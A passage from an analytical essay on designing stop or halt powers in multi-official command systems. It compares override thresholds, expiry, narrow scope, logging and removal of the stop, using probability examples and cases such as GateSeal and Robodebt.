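|---|---|---|
| Override by a larger group | A halt that loyal members cannot cancel | A commander who controls the larger group can cancel any halt |
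| Expiry | A halt that lasts until somebody acts | The commander can wait |
| Narrow scope | The power to stop everything at once | Opponents must halt many small orders separately |
| Named and logged halts | Anonymity | The commander learns whom to punish |
| Removal of the stop after commitment | The chance to halt when it matters most | The commander can declare commitment early |

An override leaves halts effective against harmful actions only if it takes more votes than starting an action does, or if a different group holds it. Suppose any five of the seven officials can start an action, any one can halt it, and any five can override the halt. If each official has a 5% chance of being compromised, the override cuts the chance that saboteurs can make a halt last from 30% to 0.4%. But five conspirators who start a harmful action can also cancel every halt that the other two order. If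 an override takes six votes, the five cannot cancel a halt, and the chance that saboteurs can make one last is 4.4%.

A wrongful halt does less harm if it expires automatically, which justifies a lower stop threshold. If expiry reduces that harm from 1,000 to 1 while the harm from a missed stop remains 1,000, the cost rule lowers the best threshold from four to two. Lido's GateSeal used expiry because customers needed their money back. Expiry also suits the power grid and missile defence, where a long halt is dangerous. It is a poor choice for surveillance or strikes because a commander could wait for the halt to expire, so those should stay halted until somebody decides to resume them.

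A narrow stop does the least harm to honest users. A saboteur who can halt only one of 50 regions leaves the other 49 running. But a leader planning mass arrests can divide them into thousands of separate orders that each look minor. If inspectors stopped 90% of 10,000 unlawful orders, 1,000 people would still go to prison. Tribunals had the same difficulty with Robodebt, because each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The system therefore needs both a narrow stop for individuals and a broader one that a court can use.

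Recording who ordered each halt lets investigators find and remove a saboteur, but it may also frighten honest members. Suppose fear of punishment reduces each member's chance of halting a harmful action from 70% to 30%. The panel still stops the action 92% of the time if one member is enough to halt it, but if four are needed, its chance falls from 87% to 13%. One remedy is to announce every halt immediately but give the name only to an inspector or a court whose members the commander cannot dismiss. Logs can also expose the commander if oversight bodies receive them directly, as Forethought proposes.

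Removing the ability to stop an action gives the strongest protection against sabotage but the weakest against a bad leader. Frankel's disable code would have removed that ability for missiles once a president had decided on war, and a missile defence system could have a similar code for use during an attack. Removing the ability to stop should require more people than starting the action did, and should apply to one operation for a limited time. Surveillance, detention and changes to a command system involve no moment comparable to a decision for war or an incoming attack, so nobody should be able to remove the ability to stop them.
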